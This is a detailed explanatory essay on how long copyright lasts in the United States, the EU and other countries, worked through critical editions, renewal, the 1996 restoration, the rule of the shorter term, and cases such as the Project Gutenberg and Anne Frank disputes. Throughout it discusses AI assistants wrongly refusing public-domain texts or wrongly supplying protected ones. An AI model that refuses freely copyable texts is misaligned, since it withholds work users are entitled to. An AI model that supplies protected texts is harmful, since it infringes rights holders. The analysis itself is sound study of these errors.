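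### Editions of old texts

An old text may have a modern editor even if it has no translator. Modernising Shakespeare's spelling adds little that copyright could protect, because changing "loue" to "love" involves no real choice. But editors must choose between words when the early texts differ. Hamlet's flesh is "solid" in one early printing and "sallied" in another, and some editors print "sullied". Nobody can own one such word, but hundreds of these choices across a play could amount to an original contribution.

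The EU's Court of Justice considered this question on 19 March 2026. The case concerned a critical edition, in which a scholar reconstructs a text from the surviving evidence and explains the decisions in notes. The Romanian scholar Dan Slușanschi had edited a Latin history that Prince Dimitrie Cantemir wrote in the early eighteenth century. Slușanschi's heirs sued over a 2015 edition that, according to Diaconiță, reproduced his entire text, including corrections he had never published, and mentioned him only in footnotes.

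The court ruled that copyright can protect a critical edition if the editor made free and creative choices, and left it to the Romanian court to decide whether Slușanschi had. Such a copyright would not remove Cantemir's own text from the public domain. According to The IPKat, the European Commission's lawyers had worried that it would.

Commentators disagree about whether the reconstructed text is protected without its notes. Diaconiță thinks it can be, because an editor who chooses between several plausible readings makes a creative choice even when expertise guides it. Cohen Jehoram, in *ECJ decision in the Călinescu case*, emphasises the court's remark that Slușanschi seemed to have made such choices in his corrections and additions. The IPKat is unconvinced, and regards reconstructing someone else's words as a technical task. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *A critical decision* (2026),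 also doubts that a reconstruction alone would be protected.

The doubters have a good point, because the better an editor reconstructs a text, the more it consists of the original author's words. But the judgment does not clearly rule out protection for the text alone. An assistant should treat an editor's notes as protected and the status of a recent editor's reconstructed text as uncertain.

An assistant that supplies only part of an edition also needs to identify which part it is supplying. Lewis Silkin explains that a court dealing with partial copying would have to separate the old text from the editor's contribution. The notes in a critical edition can help because they often record where the editor departed from the manuscript. A paragraph with several conjectured phrases may contain a good deal of the editor's work, while one that matches the manuscript word for word contains little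 or none.

Some European countries also give editors and publishers special rights that are separate from ordinary copyright:

| Right | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| First publication of an old work (EU) | A previously unpublished work that someone lawfully publishes after its copyright has expired | 25 years |
| Critical and scientific editions (optional for EU countries) | An edition of a public domain work | Up to 30 years; 25 in Germany |
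| Typographical arrangement (United Kingdom) | The layout of a published edition, against facsimile copying only | 25 years |

The first of these rights can restrict the copying of a very old text. If a scholar finds an unknown eighteenth-century poem in an archive and publishes it in France in 2020, the scholar may control copying of the poem in France until the end of 2045, although the poet died centuries ago. An assistant that relied only on the poet's dates would wrongly reproduce the poem.

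Unlike copyright, the right in critical editions does not require creativity. Germany's version requires scholarly work and a substantial difference from earlier known editions. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *EU court copyright ruling raises questions over critical works protection*, reports that the Romanian case could undermine EU law designed for such editions. A right lasting 25 or 30 years is much less useful for an edition that qualifies for full copyright. It would still matter for a careful edition that involved no creative choices.

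The British right prevents only facsimile copies, so it hardly affects an assistant that types out words. It could matter if the assistant returned a scan of the page.

The United States has no special right in first publication, but a later edition of old manuscripts can still raise copyright questions there. Emily Dickinson died in 1886, and her first editors published many of her poems in the 1890s after smoothing out her punctuation and some of her rhymes. Those versions are in the public domain. Thomas H. Johnson's 1955 edition restored her dashes from the manuscripts, and Harvard claims copyright in it. A model that recites a Dickinson poem full of dashes is probably following Johnson's text or a later one, so the date of her death isn't enough to determine whether that text is protected.

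### Matching each date to the right contributor

Many of these mistakes come from applying one person's date to another person's words. An assistant that uses the oldest date will tend to refuse too rarely, since almost every modern version of a classic is based on the work of an ancient or Victorian author. It will tend to refuse too often if it uses the newest date, since publishers keep reissuing old books with new copyright notices.

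An assistant could confuse two editions of the Loeb Classical Library's *Odyssey*, which prints the Greek beside an English translation. A. T. Murray's translation appeared in 1919 and is in the public domain in the United States. George Dimock revised it for a 1995 edition that still carries Murray's name. An assistant that applied the 1919 date to the new edition could supply Dimock's revisions without permission. If it applied the 1995 date to the old edition, it would withhold a translation that Americans may freely copy.

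The 1929 exception in the Fable 5.1 prompt has the same ambiguity. The *Odyssey* is a poem from before 1929, but Wilson's translation is not. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by applying the date to the version requested and to every contribution in it.

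## Working out the term in the United States

Once an assistant knows whose words it would supply, it can work out their copyright status in the United States through a series of checks. The United States requires more checks than most countries because Congress has rewritten the rules several times and left many older works partly under the old ones. CALI's *Copyright Duration*, a casebook chapter, explains that the original American term was 14 years, with a possible 14 more. The term is now close to a century. Terms for older works run from publication, while those for newer works usually last until 70 years after the author's death.

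The procedure below requires today's date and covers one contributor at a time, so a translated poem has to go through it twice.

1. If a federal employee wrote the text as part of the job, or a judge or legislator wrote it in that role, it is in the public domain. Stop.
2. If nobody had published the text before 1978, find out when the author wrote it. For a text written in 1978 or later, go to step 7. An older one is usually protected for 70 years after the author's death, and sometimes until the end of 2047.
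3. If someone published it before 1978, add 95 to the year of first publication. If the resulting year is over, the text is in the public domain. Stop.
4. If the published copies had no copyright notice, go to step 6.
5. If the text came out before 1964 and nobody renewed its copyright, go to step 6. Otherwise it is protected until the end of the year calculated in step 3.
6. Check whether Congress restored the copyright in 1996, as it did for many foreign works. If so, the text is protected until the end of the year calculated in step 3. If not, it is in the public domain.
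7. A text written in 1978 or later is protected for 70 years after its author's death, unless it came out before March 1989 without a notice.
8. If a text from step 7 is anonymous, pseudonymous or a work made for hire, replace that term with 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

### Government works and official law

US copyright excludes federal employees' official work, so a forecast that National Weather Service staff wrote this morning is in the public domain in the United States, just as a Dickens novel is. An assistant that doesn't check whether a text is official federal work will refuse too often, because most of these texts are recent and look like protected documents.

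A report on a government website may still be under copyright. A contractor may have written it, and the federal government can own copyrights that others transfer to it. Congress has also let some authors at military colleges own the copyright in certain work they produce there.

State governments are different, and the leading case on them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2020). Georgia's official code prints notes below each statute, including summaries of court decisions that apply it. The company LexisNexis drafted the notes for a state commission made up mostly of legislators. The nonprofit Public.Resource.Org posted the whole code online without permission, and the commission sued, claiming copyright only in the notes.

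The Court ruled for the nonprofit, five to four. Judges and legislators don't count as authors when they write as part of their official duties, so there is no copyright in that work. The commission was the notes' legal author because LexisNexis had worked for it under contract, and the rule covered the commission because it acted as an arm of the legislature.

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that notes without legal force can be protected by copyright, and pointed out that 25 other jurisdictions had similar arrangements, according to WIPO's copy of the opinion. The majority replied that dissenting opinions also lack legal force, yet are free to copy. Whether a text is free to copy depends on who wrote it and in what role.

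Two sets of notes on the same statute can therefore differ in copyright status. An assistant can supply the notes from Georgia's official code, but a private publisher's notes for its own edition may be protected. The Court also said that states may claim copyright in most of what they produce, including the work of their universities, libraries and tourism offices. A model that has learned to treat government texts as free to copy could wrongly supply a state tourism guide.

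### Texts that nobody published before 1978

Publication roughly means distributing copies to the public. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that Martin Luther King had not published "I Have a Dream" merely by delivering it to a huge crowd. Under the statute reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, selling a record before 1978 did not publish the song's lyrics either. The release date of an old record is therefore not enough to date its lyrics. An assistant needs the date when the sheet music came out or when someone registered the song.

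Suppose a user pastes in a letter that Ernest Hemingway wrote in 1925 and asks for a clean copy. If the letter has never been published, its copyright lasts for 70 years after Hemingway's death in 1961, until the end of 2031. A model that didn't check whether the letter had been published might add 95 years to 1925 and conclude that the copyright expired at the end of 2020, eleven years too early. Even if the user owns the physical letter, the copyright belongs to the writer or the writer's heirs, not to the person who received it.

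The date changes if someone published the letter between 1978 and 2002. Congress wanted to encourage owners to publish old manuscripts, so it protected any published in those years until at least the end of 2047. A letter first published in the 1981 selection of Hemingway's correspondence has that longer term. So does a Mark Twain letter first published in the University of California Press edition of 1988, although Twain died in 1910.

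Skipping this step can also cause overrefusal. For example, a diary whose author died in 1940 and whose family first published it in 2015 has been in the public domain since the start of 2011. Counting 95 years from publication would wrongly treat it as protected until 2110.

Some authors registered unpublished works before 1978, as songwriters and playwrights often did. For these works, the registration year replaces the publication year in the later steps.

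If nobody knows when the author died, anyone can ask the Copyright Office for a certified report once 95 years have passed since the text's publication or 120 years since its creation, whichever comes first. If the Office's records don't indicate that the author was alive within the last 70 years, a person who relies on the report in good faith has a complete defence against an infringement claim.

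### The 95-year formula

A text published before 1978 that kept its copyright is protected for 95 years, and the last year always runs to 31 December:

- Last day of protection: 31 December of the publication year + 95
- First day in the public domain: 1 January of the publication year + 96

The 95 years consist of a first term of 28 years and a renewal term of 67. A text from 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, and a text from 1931, such as Pearl S. Buck's *The Good Earth*, enters it on 1 January 2027.

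The lyrics of "Singin' in the Rain" are a simple case. Arthur Freed's words came out as sheet music in 1929, and the 95-year term ran through the end of 2024, so they have been free to copy in the United States since 1 January 2025. Nobody needs to check for a copyright notice or renewal, because even a copyright that met every requirement would have expired. Recordings of the song have separate rights with a different term, but those rights don't affect a user who copies only the words.

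The formula doesn't use the date of the author's death, and a model that applies the modern rule of life plus 70 years to older works will make errors in both directions. Freed died in 1973, so the modern rule would wrongly keep the lyrics protected until the end of 2043. Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* came out in 1952, and under the same rule its copyright would expire at the end of 2031, 16 years too early.

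The publication year must also be that of the version the user will get. LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025) lists the first four Nancy Drew novels among the works from 1930. The publisher began issuing heavily rewritten versions of the early books in 1959, starting with *The Secret of the Old Clock*. A model asked for the opening of the 1930 novel might reproduce the 1959 text, which is protected until the end of 2054.

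### Why the model needs today's date

Treisman (2025) reported in *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026* that copyrights on works published in 1930 expire at the start of 2026. Another year's works follow each January. An assistant can find the latest publication year that is certainly out of copyright by subtracting 96 from the current year, which gives 1930 in 2026 and 1931 in 2027.

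A model that has memorised a cutoff year instead will eventually be wrong, and the year it memorised may already be long out of date. Congress added 20 years to existing copyrights in 1998, and no more published works reached the end of their terms until 2019. For about two decades, American libraries and websites could correctly tell readers that anything published before 1923 was in the public domain. Much of that advice is still online and probably in training data. A model that followed it today would refuse to supply *The Great Gatsby*, which was published in 1925 and entered the public domain in 2021.

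A fixed year in a company's instructions, such as 1929 in Claude's prompt, becomes outdated in the same way and always causes overrefusal. Storing the formula instead avoids this unless Congress changes the copyright term again.

To apply the formula, a model needs the current date, which it can't learn from training because training ended months or years before the conversation. If its instructions don't include the date, it may use the last year that its training data covers well. In 2026, a model that used 2025 would withhold *As I Lay Dying*, from 1930, and one that used 2027 would supply *The Good Earth* too early. Companies can prevent both errors by giving the model the date or a clock it can check.

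### Notice and renewal

Protection for American works published after 1930 but before March 1989 may depend on whether the owner completed the required formalities. The table gives the rules for those works and, for comparison, for newer ones.

| First published | No copyright notice | Notice, but no renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–1963 | Protection lost on publication | Protection lost after 28 years |
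| 1964–1977 | Protection lost on publication | Protected, because renewal is automatic |
| 1978–February 1989 | Protection lost unless someone corrected the omission | Protected, no renewal required |
| March 1989 onwards | Protected | Protected, no renewal required |

American works published without a notice before 1978 permanently lost their copyright, according to a Copyright Office circular reproduced by Project Gutenberg, the free e-book library. For works published from 1978 to February 1989, the 1976 Copyright Act let owners save the copyright by correcting the omission within five years, for example by adding notices to unsold copies, as Gasaway explains in *When U.S. Works Pass Into the Public Domain*.

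A model that skips the notice check will refuse some texts that it could supply, such as a campaign pamphlet from 1950 that never had a notice. The opposite mistake, supplying a protected text, is easier to make because plain text files often leave out the copyright page. A notice missing from the file is therefore weak evidence that the printed edition had none. A model that treated every such file as a text published without notice would release many protected books.

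For books published from 1931 to 1963 with a proper notice, the length of copyright depends on renewal, which owners had to file for during the 28th year. Andre Norton's science fiction novel *Plague Ship* was published in 1956 under the pen name Andrew North, and searches have found no renewal. Its first term ended on 31 December 1984, so it has been in the public domain since 1 January 1985. Norton died in 2005, and a model that calculated the term from her death would withhold the book until the end of 2075.

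Hemingway's widow, by contrast, renewed the copyright in *The Old Man and the Sea* in 1980, the 28th year after publication, so the novel remains protected until the end of 2047. Only the renewal distinguishes the two books, because their dates and notices look alike.

A model that doesn't check for a renewal will refuse too often if it assumes that every mid-century book is protected, and too rarely if it assumes that none is. Most copyright owners never renewed, so assuming protection is wrong more often. But popular books are the most likely to have been renewed and to be requested, so assuming no protection could do more harm.

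An assistant also has to look for the right renewal. A novel may have appeared first as a magazine serial, and a story in a 1950 magazine may have a renewal of its own even if the magazine has none. An assistant that searched only for the magazine's title could reproduce a protected story.

In 1992 Congress made renewal automatic, but only for copyrights that began between 1964 and 1977. A book from 1963 needed a renewal by the end of 1991, while a book from 1964 is protected for 95 years even if its owner never filed anything. A model that applies the renewal requirement to later books would wrongly classify unrenewed books from 1964 to 1977 as public domain.

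### Foreign works and the 1996 restoration

A foreign work that failed the notice or renewal test may still be protected. For much of the twentieth century, American law protected foreign authors only if their countries protected Americans in return and an American printer had produced the book. Foreign authors also had to meet the same notice and renewal requirements as Americans, and many didn't.

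The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 but at first left those works in the public domain, which annoyed other members. A 1994 trade agreement made the convention's rules enforceable through the World Trade Organization, and Congress responded by granting copyright to many foreign works from 1 January 1996. The U.S. Code's *Copyright in restored works* sets the main conditions for a published text:

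- At least one author or rights holder was a citizen or resident of an eligible foreign country when the author created the work. Nearly every country is eligible.
- The work first came out in an eligible country, and nobody published it in the United States within the next 30 days.
- On the restoration date, usually 1 January 1996, the copyright had not expired in the work's home country.
- The work lacked US protection because of a missed formality or because the United States did not recognise copyrights from that country.

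Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's short novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* meets all four conditions. A Moscow magazine published it in November 1962, when the Soviet Union had no copyright treaty with the United States, so Americans could copy the Russian text without permission. English translations reached American readers in 1963, more than 30 days after the Russian publication. Solzhenitsyn was still alive in 1996, and the novel was under copyright in Russia. Congress therefore gave the Russian text the rest of the 95-year term, which lasts until the end of 2057. The English translations have separate terms.

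A model that stopped at the renewal step would find no American renewal for the Russian text and release it. Restoration can only add protection, so any errors from skipping the restoration step are underrefusals.

A model that assumes every foreign work qualifies for restoration will overrefuse instead. For example, a Canadian novel from 1935 is in the public domain in the United States if its US copyright was never renewed and its author died in 1940. At the time, Canada protected works for 50 years after the author's death, so the novel's Canadian copyright expired at the end of 1990, and Congress did not restore its US copyright.

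The 30-day condition excludes many British bestsellers from copyright restoration. George Orwell's *1984* came out in London on 8 June 1949 and in New York five days later, so it could never qualify. It is protected in the United States until the end of 2044 because its owners renewed the copyright.

Orchestra conductors, musicians and publishers who had relied on foreign works that were free to use challenged the law in *Golan v. Holder* (2012). They argued that a work in the public domain must stay there, partly because the Constitution allows copyright only for "limited Times". They said the limited time for a work that had never been protected was zero and had already passed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to two. It reasoned that a limited time has to begin before it can end, and that the Constitution does not make the public domain "a territory that works may never exit".

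The owners got no extra years to make up for the time without protection. Congress let people who had already been using a restored work, such as publishers with copies in stock, continue until the owner gave notice. They then had a year to sell their existing copies. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 1996, so they are unlikely to qualify as earlier users.

After *Golan*, an assistant can't assume that a foreign text is still in the public domain in the United States because an old source described it that way. A library guide from 1990 could have correctly described the Russian text of Solzhenitsyn's novel as public domain there, but a model that repeated this now would be wrong.

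Some foreign works published before 1931 may also still be protected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has treated some works published abroad without a US copyright notice as unpublished. In a 2008 case about sculptures that first appeared in France in 1917, protection therefore lasted until 70 years after the last surviving artist died. Other courts may not follow the Ninth Circuit, and many scholars think it was wrong. Still, several leading AI companies are based in California, so they have some reason to be careful with a foreign-language book from the 1920s whose author died after 1955.

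### Works from 1978 onwards

The rule is much simpler for texts written in 1978 or later, which are protected until the end of the 70th year after the author's death. If two people wrote a text as a joint work, the 70 years begin when the second of them dies.

An assistant doesn't need to know when an author died to apply this rule today, because even a novel written in 1978 by someone who died that year would be protected until the end of 2048. Until then, the term cannot have expired for any text written in 1978 or later. Such a text can still be free for another reason, for instance because a federal employee wrote it or because it was published in 1980 without a copyright notice and nobody corrected the omission. A model that relies on how dated a text feels could wrongly conclude that the copyright has expired on a 1979 software manual that nobody has sold for decades.

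A work made for hire is usually something an employee writes as part of the job, such as a staff reporter's article. The law treats the employer, often a company, as the author, so the term doesn't depend on when the writer dies. It lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. A staff article published in 2025 is therefore protected until the end of 2120.

For published texts, the distinction makes no difference to an assistant's answer today. Copyright in texts published before 1978 lasts 95 years whoever wrote them, and texts published from 1978 onwards are all still protected. The distinction does matter for unpublished business papers. Suppose an engineer wrote an internal company report in 1909 and died in 1910. A model that counted from the engineer's death would treat the report as out of copyright, but it is protected for 120 years from its creation,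 until the end of 2029. If the engineer had written it in 1904 and died in 1960, the same mistake would lead the model to overrefuse, because the report has been out of copyright since the start of 2025.

### Where "old means free" goes wrong

Many people, and probably many models, use a much shorter rule: old texts are free and newer ones are protected. In its most careful form for 2026, the rule would release everything written in 1930 or earlier and withhold everything else. It gives the right answer for "Singin' in the Rain", *The Old Man and the Sea* and the Russian text of Solzhenitsyn's novel. It gives the wrong one for these:

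| Text | "Old means free" | Full procedure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Supreme Court opinion from 2020 | Protected | Public domain from the start | Overrefusal |
| Notes in Georgia's current official code | Protected | Public domain from the start | Overrefusal |
| An American pamphlet from 1950 without a notice | Protected | Public domain since 1950 | Overrefusal |
| *Plague Ship* (1956), with no renewal | Protected | Public domain since 1985 | Overrefusal |
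| An unpublished Hemingway letter from 1925 | Free | Protected until the end of 2031 | Underrefusal |
| A Twain letter first published in 1988 | Free | Protected until the end of 2047 | Underrefusal |

The shortcut would let a model reproduce some protected texts, mostly private papers. A model is unlikely to have memorised an unpublished letter, but a user could paste one in, or a search tool could fetch it from an archive's website. The shortcut would also make a model refuse a much larger amount of unprotected text, including recent laws and court opinions and most American books from the middle of the twentieth century.

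Judging copyright by a work's age is even less reliable when a model has only a general impression that the work is old and doesn't consider the year it was published. *The Old Man and the Sea* is more than 70 years old and its author has been dead for over 60, so such a model might well wrongly release the text.

An assistant can avoid many of these errors without looking anything up. It can usually recognise a statute or a court opinion from the text itself, and it needs only the publication year and today's date to apply the 95-year formula. But for an American book published from 1931 to 1963, it can't determine whether copyright still applies without evidence about the notice and the renewal. If it has neither, it should estimate the probability that the book is still protected.

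## Working out the term in other countries and choosing whose law applies

Outside the United States, an assistant usually needs the year the author died rather than the year the text was published. The arithmetic is simple, but countries add different numbers of years to the year of death, and some shorten the term for foreign works. Users in Toronto, London and New York can need different answers about the same book, so the assistant has to decide whose law to apply.

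### Counting from the author's death

Under the Berne Convention's rules on duration, which IPPT's *Article 7* reproduces, member countries must protect most works for the author's life plus at least 50 years. They may choose a longer term. The years start on 1 January after the author's death, so the exact date of death doesn't matter:

- Last day of protection: 31 December of the year of death + term
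- First day in the public domain: 1 January of the year of death + term + 1

The European Union requires its members to protect works for 70 years after the author's death, and the United Kingdom uses the same term. George Orwell died in January 1950, so his novels entered the public domain in both places on 1 January 2021.

Other countries have longer or shorter terms. Mexico has one of the longest, at 100 years after the author's death. The poet Octavio Paz died in 1998, so Mexico protects his work until 2098, 30 years longer than the EU does. Mexico reached 100 years through a series of extensions, so for authors who died around the middle of the twentieth century, an assistant would have to check whether the copyright had already expired under an earlier, shorter term.

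Copyright lasts for 60 years after the author's death in India, and for 50 in China and New Zealand. J. R. R. Tolkien died in 1973, so New Zealanders have been free to copy *The Lord of the Rings* since the start of 2024. A trade agreement with the EU requires New Zealand to move to 70 years by 2028.

Canada is the country where a model is most likely to have learned an outdated rule. It used 50 years until 30 December 2022, when it changed to 70 without reviving any copyright that had already expired. The correct rule for Canada therefore depends on when the author died:

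- If the author died in 1971 or earlier, the term was 50 years and has ended.
- If the author died in 1972 or later, the term is 70 years, so the first of these works become free in 2043.

In Canada, a model that still ended every copyright 50 years after the author's death would release Tolkien's books 20 years early, while one that always used 70 years would withhold T. S. Eliot's poems, which have been out of copyright there since 2016. Australia also moved from 50 to 70 years, in 2005, so the longer term applies there only to authors who died in 1955 or later.

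Extending the copyright term sometimes revives copyrights that have expired. When the EU harmonised its terms, each member had to protect any work that was still under copyright in at least one member state on 1 July 1995. British copyright in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's books had run out at the end of 1994. Britain restored it a year later, and it lasted until the end of 2014. An assistant therefore needs to know both how many years an extension added and whether it revived expired copyrights.

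### Joint authors and hidden names

For a jointly written work, the EU counts the copyright term from the death of the last surviving author. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* together. Adorno died in 1969 and Horkheimer in 1973, so the German text is protected in the EU until the end of 2043. An assistant that looked up only Adorno would treat the text as out of copyright four years too early.

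When the author is unknown, there is no date of death to count from, so the EU protects the text for 70 years after its lawful publication. The Berne minimum is 50 years. This rule doesn't apply to a pen name that leaves no doubt about who the author is. "George Orwell" is well known as the pen name of Eric Blair, so the term runs from Blair's death.

The Italian novelist who writes as Elena Ferrante has never confirmed a real name. *My Brilliant Friend* came out in Italian in 2011, so its copyright provisionally ends in 2081. If the author comes forward before then, the term becomes the author's life plus 70 years. An assistant can't calculate a final date for such a book, but for now it only needs to classify the book as protected.

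### Longer terms in France and Spain

The EU's 70-year term has exceptions, because the EU let longer national terms continue if they were already running on 1 July 1995. Two of these exceptions affect well-known books.

France lengthened copyrights to make up for sales that authors lost during the world wars. The extension is 6 years and 152 days for the First World War and 8 years and 120 days for the Second. France's highest civil court held in 2007 that the modern 70-year term generally absorbs these extensions, so most French prose and poetry gets only the ordinary 70 years.

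Songs are an exception, because France already protected them for 70 years after the author's death when the EU adopted that term. The words of a French song from the 1930s whose writer died in 1950 stay protected until the end of April 2029, more than eight years longer than a novel by the same person.

Authors whom France officially recognises as having died for the country get another 30 years. Saint-Exupéry, who disappeared on a military flight in July 1944, is the best-known example. His French term consists of the old 50 years, the 30 extra years and the Second World War extension:

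50 years + 30 years + 8 years and 120 days = 88 years and 120 days

The French term for *The Little Prince*, counted from 1 January 1945, runs to 30 April 2033. The book has been out of copyright in Germany since 2015, so a model that applied the German date in France would start supplying the text there 18 years too early.

Spain used to protect works for 80 years after the author's death, and still does for authors who died before 7 December 1987. Federico García Lorca died in 1936, so his plays entered the public domain in Germany in 2007 but in Spain, his own country, only in 2017.

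### Three works in ten countries

The table applies these rules to Orwell's *1984* (1949), Eliot's *The Waste Land* (1922) and Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* (1943). Orwell died in 1950, Eliot in 1965 and Saint-Exupéry in 1944. The last number in each cell is the year the text enters the public domain.

| Country | *1984* | *The Waste Land* | *The Little Prince* (French text) |
|---|---|---|---|
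| United States | 1949 + 95 + 1 = 2045 | 1922 + 75 + 1 = 1998 | 1943 + 95 + 1 = 2039 |
| United Kingdom, Germany | 1950 + 70 + 1 = 2021 | 1965 + 70 + 1 = 2036 | 1944 + 70 + 1 = 2015 |
| France | 1950 + 70 + 1 = 2021 | 1965 + 70 + 1 = 2036 | 88 years and 120 days from January 1945 = May 2033 |
| Spain | 1950 + 80 + 1 = 2031 | 1965 + 80 + 1 = 2046 | 1944 + 80 + 1 = 2025 |
| India | 1950 + 60 + 1 = 2011 | 1965 + 60 + 1 = 2026 | 1944 + 60 + 1 = 2005 |
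| Australia | 1950 + 50 + 1 = 2001 | 1965 + 70 + 1 = 2036 | 1944 + 50 + 1 = 1995 |
| Canada, China, New Zealand | 1950 + 50 + 1 = 2001 | 1965 + 50 + 1 = 2016 | 1944 + 50 + 1 = 1995 |

The American terms run from publication. *The Waste Land* has a shorter American term because its 75 years ran out just before the 1998 extension. The Spanish figures are based on the cautious reading that Spain's 80-year term covers foreign authors as well as Spanish ones.

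The three works leave copyright in almost the opposite order in the United States and Britain. *The Waste Land* was the first to do so in the United States and will be the last in Britain. A model that had learned only the works' American status would wrongly withhold *1984* in London and wrongly supply *The Waste Land*.

The dates for *The Little Prince* apply only to Saint-Exupéry's French text. Most English-speaking users will expect the translation by Katherine Woods, who died in 1968. Her translation is protected in both Britain and the United States until the end of 2038. An assistant could give a British user the French original or its own new translation, but not Woods's.

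### The rule of the shorter term

Under the rule of the shorter term, some countries protect a foreign work no longer than its home country does. The rule is the default under the Berne Convention, but any member can opt out through its own legislation.

The European Union requires its members to apply the rule of the shorter term when the work comes from outside the EU and the author is not an EU national. The United Kingdom and India also apply it. The United States doesn't, so *1984* remains protected there although its British copyright has ended. When the United States restored foreign copyrights in 1996, it took the home country's term into account, but only as of a single date.

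To apply the rule, an assistant can work through four steps:

1. Calculate the term as if the work were a local one.
2. Find the home country, which is normally the country where the work first came out.
3. Calculate when copyright ends in the home country.
4. Use the earlier of the two dates, unless the country doesn't apply the rule or a treaty overrides it.

Suppose a user in Paris asks for the whole of Robert Frost's "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening". Frost died in 1963, so a term of life plus 70 years would protect the poem until the end of 2033. But Frost was American and the poem first appeared in an American magazine in 1923, so its home country is the United States, where copyright lasted for 95 years from publication and ended on 31 December 2018. The earlier date applies, so the poem has been out of copyright in France since 1 January 2019.

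A user in Berlin should get a different answer. Germany and the United States signed a copyright treaty in 1892 that gives American citizens the same protection in Germany as Germans have. The treaty is still in force and contains no comparison of terms. EU law allows this because members could keep any longer protection they already granted in 1993 under their international obligations. Frost therefore gets the full German term.

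| User's country | Local term | Shorter American term applies? | Free from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1923 + 95 + 1 = 2019 | Not relevant | 2019 |
| France, United Kingdom | 1963 + 70 + 1 = 2034 | Yes | 2019 |
| Germany | 1963 + 70 + 1 = 2034 | No, because of the 1892 treaty | 2034 |
| Canada | 1963 + 50 + 1 = 2014 | Makes no difference | 2014 |

A model that applied only "life plus 70" would refuse to supply the poem in Paris for 15 years too long, while one that applied the shorter-term rule but not the treaty would supply it in Berlin 15 years too early. The second mistake is easy to make because the directive contains the rule but doesn't name the treaty on which the exception depends. It also affects many texts, because the treaty covers every American author who died less than 70 years ago and whose work is already free in the United States.

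The rule can shorten a term but never lengthen it. *The Little Prince* was first published in New York and is protected in the United States until the end of 2038, but that doesn't extend its copyright in Britain.

Finding the home country can also be difficult. *The Waste Land* appeared in magazines in London and New York within days of each other in October 1922. The Berne Convention treats publication in two countries within 30 days as simultaneous, and if only one of them was a member, that country counts as the home country. The United States was not then a member, which suggests that the home country is Britain and supports the date of 2036 for France. If a court treated the United States as the home country because it has since joined, someone could argue that the French copyright ended long ago. An assistant should not rely on that argument to supply the whole poem.

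### Which law a court would apply

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a case about Tarzan (BGH, *I ZR 49/13*, 2014) that infringement depends on the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. An owner who complains about copying in Germany can therefore rely on German law, even against a website run from Utah.

A company can't avoid this by naming one country's law in its terms of service. It can only choose which countries' laws its assistant checks before answering. Two disputes over free online books show how much that choice matters.

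### Project Gutenberg and the German books

Project Gutenberg, an American charity, checked copyright only under US law. Its collection included German texts by Heinrich Mann, Thomas Mann and Alfred Döblin that were old enough to be out of copyright in the United States. The three writers had died in 1950, 1955 and 1957, so German copyright in the texts had years left to run. The publisher S. Fischer, which held the German rights, sued over 18 works, including *Buddenbrooks* and *Death in Venice*.

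In *S. Fischer Verlag GmbH vs. Project Gutenberg Literary Archive Foundation* (2018), the District Court of Frankfurt am Main ruled for the publisher. Project Gutenberg argued that it operated only in the United States and that it told foreign readers on its site to check their own country's law before downloading. The court found that Project Gutenberg also aimed the site at Germans, since it offered German books, had some pages in German and promised its books to "anyone anywhere". The court treated the warning as evidence that Project Gutenberg knew it had foreign readers.

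The court objected to using the provider's own law mainly because access around the world would then depend on where the provider was based. This objection is strong, because under that rule a company could move to New Zealand and supply Tolkien's novels to readers everywhere.

Project Gutenberg argued in *Lawsuit is Settled* that it had no presence in Germany, and that the owner should pursue people who infringed copyright there instead of making a foreign charity police German rights. It added that many Americans speak or study German, so German books don't necessarily target Germany. These are serious arguments, but they are weaker when made by a large AI company with offices and paying customers in Germany.

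The publisher wanted the books removed altogether, but the court accepted geoblocking, which estimates a visitor's country from their IP address and denies access on that basis. Project Gutenberg objected that people could get around a block, but the court said that making unlawful access harder was enough.

An appeal failed in April 2019. *International online platform liable for copyright infringement* (Henrich, 2019) reports that the appeal court considered it irrelevant that Project Gutenberg made no profit. The court confirmed that the charity had to keep the books out of Germany but didn't have to delete them for everyone else.

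Project Gutenberg had meanwhile blocked far more than the court required. Fearing more lawsuits, it shut German visitors out of its entire collection of more than 50,000 books, including German classics that had been free in Germany for a century. This overrefusal lasted until the parties settled in October 2021. Under the settlement, it blocks only e-books by the three authors, and only until each author's German copyright expires.

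Those dates also show why a list of blocked books has to be updated as copyrights expire. Heinrich Mann's works were already free in Germany by the time of the settlement, and Thomas Mann's became free on 1 January 2026. Only Döblin's are still protected, until the end of 2027. An assistant that had learned from reports of the lawsuit that supplying *Buddenbrooks* in Germany was illegal would now be wrong.

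In November 2025, a Munich court applied German law and held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of German songs. The songs were recent enough that nobody disputed their copyright term, but the same approach would apply to a poem that is in the public domain in the United States but still protected in Germany.

### Anne Frank's manuscripts

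Anne Frank died in 1945, so the 70-year term for her writing ended in most of Europe at the end of 2015. In the Netherlands, parts of her manuscripts are protected until 2037. Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* traces the difference to an older Dutch rule for works first published after the author's death. Some passages were first published in a 1986 scholarly edition, and the Netherlands kept the longer term they already had.

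In 2021, the Anne Frank Foundation, which looks after the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, and two partners put a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts online for free. One partner, an association registered in Belgium, owned the website's domain name. The manuscripts were in the public domain in Belgium. The site blocked visitors from the Netherlands, and visitors from permitted countries had to click a button to confirm where they were.

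The Anne Frank Fund, a separate organisation that owns the copyright, sued in the Netherlands. Dutch readers could get past the block with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. The Fund lost in two lower courts, and the Dutch Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether the site was communicating the manuscripts to the Dutch public.

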